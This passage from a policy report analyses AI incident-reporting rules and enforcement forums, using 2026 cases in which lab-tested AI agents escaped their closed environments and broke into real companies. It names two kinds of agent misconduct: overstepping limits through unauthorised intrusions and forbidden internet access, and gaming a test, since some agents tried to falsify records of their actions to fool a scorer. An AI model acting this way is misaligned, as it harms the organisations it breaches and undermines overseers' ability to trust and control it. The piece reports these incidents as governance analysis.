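Regulators and legislators can do their job in Rasmussen's hierarchy only if they hear about trouble early enough and have the power to act. AI companies now answer to regulators in the EU and a few American states. But most reporting rules there concern deaths, injuries and other serious harm, and the 2026 break-ins injured no one.

### Who must report what

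| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems on the EU market | A serious incident | National authorities or, for some providers, the EU's AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU code of practice | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, if they sign | A serious incident involving the model | The AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
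| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | As in California | The state | 72 hours |

The details of Article 73 come from Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law as amended in July 2026. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must investigate it, and must warn the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the causes.

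Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but only to high-risk systems, such as those that filter job applications or assess borrowers. The rules that define high-risk systems take effect on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as toys and lifts, so Article 73 probably binds almost nobody yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that most systems already on the market in December 2027 will have to meet the high-risk requirements only if someone substantially modifies those systems later.

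A company can refuse to sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* and show in another way that it complies with the AI Act (*Overview of the Code of Practice*, artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025). OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it. The code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives companies five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. A report must include the chain of events and an analysis of root causes (Future of Life Institute, 2025), which is much the same information an investigator would want when drawing an AcciMap. The company must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

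Sidhu and colleagues describe the California and New York laws and note that New York amended its law to adopt California's definition of a critical safety incident. The governor's office announced New York's 72-hour deadline when the governor signed the law in December 2025. The law was due to take effect in January 2027.

None of these deadlines starts until the company learns of the incident. Under the code, the company must know that its model was involved (ALLAI, 2025). Anthropic did not discover its January break-in until August, so no deadline could have started for seven months.

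### A break-in that injured no one

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The table compares them with the intrusion at Hugging Face.

| Critical safety incident | Does the intrusion qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing or copying them, that results in death or injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No |
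| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The fourth category excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it. This exclusion probably does not apply to ExploitGym, which tested hacking. Some agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, mostly to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI could argue that a scorer is not a safety control and that cheating on a test does not make a catastrophe more likely. Anthropic would have an easier argument, since it found no evidence of deliberate deception in its four break-ins. Each company would be the first to decide whether it had to report itself.

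Article 73 does not cover the intrusion either, because most of the agents ran on an internal research model that was not for sale as a high-risk system. The code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits the intrusion much better, if the Act covers a model in testing.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the organisation that decides how personal data are used to report many breaches of those data within 72 hours. Oddly, a company hacked by an AI agent might therefore have to report the breach, while the lab that launched the agent might not.

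A broader duty to report might not have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI discovered the compromise of its package server on 5 July. With a 15-day deadline, it could have waited until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had locked the agents out. If the 15 days had started in late May, when a team first saw the message board and the forbidden internet access, a regulator would have heard about the problem a month before the intrusion. But none of the four rules clearly requires a lab to report such warning signs.

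### The dispute over the EU's research exemption

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service, but not testing "in real world conditions". OpenAI and Anthropic had meant to keep their agents in closed environments, but the agents reached real companies. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the exemption applies to such an escape. Under the Act, a plan for real-world testing sets out objectives, methods and duration, which suggests that the drafters had deliberate trials in mind.

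According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), some lawyers argue that the exemption puts the labs' testing beyond the law's reach. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the European Commission to settle the question. He thinks the law would need updating if the exemption turned out to be that broad.

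The Commission has said that using a model internally might count as placing it on the market, and that it will decide case by case. Lagodinsky replied that this does not give companies legal certainty. The Act's definitions are of only limited help to the Commission, because putting a system into service includes a company's own use of it only when that use is within the EU.

On the wording alone, the companies seem to have the better argument for models that existed only inside the lab. Their position is weaker for models already on sale. About 5% of the agents in the Hugging Face case ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. If OpenAI had already released that model in the EU, it could hardly call the test pre-release.

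The Commission may not need to rely on the reporting rules, because developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Fortune (2026) quotes a Commission statement that includes "loss of control" and "cyber offense" among these risks. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites people familiar with the matter who say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could then examine what the companies knew before the tests began, which is more useful for accountability than checking whether they reported the incidents on time.

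### Do existing duties leave any trace?

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, looked for signs that companies had met such duties when deployed systems failed. They narrowed 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database to 480 by keeping only incidents from 2020 to 2026 and removing scams, deliberate misuse, misinformation and copyright disputes. A program then searched the reports and their metadata for evidence on nine provisions of the EU AI Act, the GDPR and a voluntary risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency. It coded each provision that applied as compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or lacking enough evidence.

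The program found no evidence of the post-release monitoring that the AI Act requires in 77.1% of incidents. It found no evidence of a serious-incident report in 82.9% of the cases where it classed that requirement as relevant. Companies had recalled, suspended or removed the system in 57.5% of incidents, but usually in response to outside pressure. Of the 219 incidents relevant to the GDPR, 92.2% lacked enough evidence for a verdict. The program coded 47 incidents as non-compliant under at least two of the three regimes.

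These figures do not show that companies broke the law. The AI Act's high-risk duties had not taken effect, and many of the systems may not have been high-risk or on the EU market. NIST's framework is optional. A company could also have sent a regulator a confidential report that no journalist saw. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that missing public evidence is different from a proven breach, but their label "non-compliant" obscures the difference.

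In the most striking result, companies met the monitoring requirement at least partly in 87.5% of the incidents they detected themselves, compared with 5.3% of those outsiders found. This comparison is also flawed because the program used the way an incident was detected as part of its evidence of monitoring, so a company that caught its own failure was almost certain to score well.

Companies' own monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents in the study, or 5%. The true share is probably higher, because problems that companies find and fix quietly may never appear in the database. Still, a law whose deadlines start when the company becomes aware of a failure will miss many failures if outsiders usually notice them first.

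### Duties that fall between companies

In December 2025, 36 experts from 12 countries discussed serious AI incidents at a closed session of the Athens Roundtable in London. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises ideas that had notable support there, though not necessarily from everyone. One finding was that accountability is fragmented along the value chain. Confidentiality clauses often stop companies from seeing one another's data, so nobody can trace whether a harm came from the base model, a later modification or the way a customer used it. Each company can then plausibly say the problem began elsewhere.

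Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on it, takes on the provider's duties. But The Future Society notes that people dispute the criteria in practice, and that companies further down the chain often lack the technical capacity to tell whether their changes count as substantial. The European Commission also proposed a directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove who caused a harm, but withdrew it in early 2025.

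The summary recommends minimum duties for each role in the chain and suggests considering strict liability for some serious incidents, so that victims would not have to prove fault. Minimum duties would have helped in the Anthropic cases, where both Anthropic and its contractor Irregular could have checked the network connections and neither did so properly. Strict liability would settle who pays, but a company might pay without ever having to explain what went wrong.

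The experts also warned that reporting rules without enforcement only document incidents faster. Disclosure rules depend on regulators having both the expertise to understand a report and the legal authority to act on it, and according to the summary, they rarely have both.

### The forums that acted

Several public bodies did start inquiries after the break-ins. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a Senate subcommittee and a group of state attorneys general are looking into the OpenAI case. The attorneys general of Alabama, California, Florida and Montana are making separate inquiries. The European Commission is looking at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

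| Forum | What it can demand | What it can impose |
|---|---|---|
| Senate subcommittee | Documents and testimony, by subpoena | No fines or orders to change a product, but it can publish findings and propose laws |
| FTC | Documents, written answers and testimony | Orders to stop unfair or deceptive practices; fines mostly for breaking an existing order or rule |
| State attorneys general | Documents and testimony, under state law | Lawsuits for penalties and court orders; California's can also enforce SB 53 |
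| European Commission | Information and access to models, including source code | Fines of up to 3% of yearly sales; restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model |

The American inquiries have an advantage over SB 53 in that they do not depend on its definition of an incident. The FTC can ask whether a company misled the public about its safeguards, even if nobody was hurt. But this focus on deception also limits its inquiry, since a company can run a reckless test without promising anyone it was safe. The state inquiries have already gone beyond letters. California's attorney general has served an investigative subpoena, and Florida's has asked a court for a temporary injunction.

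The Commission's powers look the most suitable on paper, but it has moved slowly. Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, reported that by 31 July the Commission was talking to both companies. Constantin reports that the companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. A provider must answer such a request, and the Commission can fine it for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. On 6 December, Stanciuc reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies and that formal proceedings might begin that month or in January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had breached any organisations based in the EU.

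Article 93 of the AI Act allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This contradicts Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who advises the Irish government on AI, who told MLex that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that fines are the most it can impose. More plausibly, he said that removing a model from the market may achieve little if people can still get it online. It would achieve even less against an internal model that the company never planned to sell.

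None of these forums is well placed to examine its own part in an accident. A Senate subcommittee is unlikely to conclude that Congress should have required labs to report internal incidents, and the Commission has little reason to ask whether its guidance on the research exemption came too late. An investigator who relied only on their findings could produce a map with nothing at its top two levels.

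### An investigator that cannot punish

After the Tempe crash, the National Transportation Safety Board directed four of its six recommendations to government bodies. The board can subpoena records and witnesses, but it cannot fine anyone, and nobody has to follow its recommendations.

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in nine American industries and explained why this weakness can be useful. The board does not regulate anyone, is insulated from politics and lets outside parties take part in its investigations, where they learn what happened. This makes companies more willing to cooperate. Aviation uses the same principle for voluntary reports. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates airlines, so it had NASA run the reporting system, and NASA can promise anonymity.

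Wei and Heim also found that few systems try to serve both learning and accountability, because an employee who fears a fine will not volunteer a report. A regulator may also prefer not to hear about incidents that would make it look bad. Wei and Heim suggest that a government with both goals might need a separate system for each. The Commission has tried to ease companies' fears within a single system. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though it is not yet clear whether companies will trust this.

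An AI investigation board could compare cases across companies and notice, for example, that three competing labs had used the same contractor. It could interview staff without their employer choosing the questions. It could also examine what OpenAI excluded from METR and Redwood Research's review, such as how the behaviour arose in training and how well the safeguards worked.

Some objections to such a board are practical. A plane crash is hard to miss, but a lab may not know that its agent has broken into another company, and the board could not investigate an incident nobody had found. Publishing details would also be riskier than it is for plane crashes. Wei and Heim point out that sharing information about safety hazards helps others learn, while sharing security weaknesses can help attackers. A report on an AI break-in would usually contain both kinds of information. The board would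 also have to compete with the labs it investigates to hire people who understand frontier models.

A more basic objection is that a board without the power to punish cannot hold anyone to account by itself. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB described Uber's failures in detail, but no court ruled on the company's liability. The FTC, the attorneys general and the Commission should therefore stay involved, but this is a weak reason not to create such a board. Those bodies have to decide who broke a duty, and they would do that better with an independent account of what happened. Some of the protections that encourage witnesses to talk would have to remain, so prosecutors might need to gather parts of the evidence again themselves.

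When Wei and Heim surveyed the field in November 2025, policymakers in Washington and several states had called for AI incident reporting or were considering proposals for it. A new agency would do little about the kind of break-in seen in 2026 if it inherited California's definition of an incident. Legislators would also have to cover escapes that injure no one and serious warnings about internal models. They would need to set a reporting deadline of days and provide for someone on duty who could order a test stopped.
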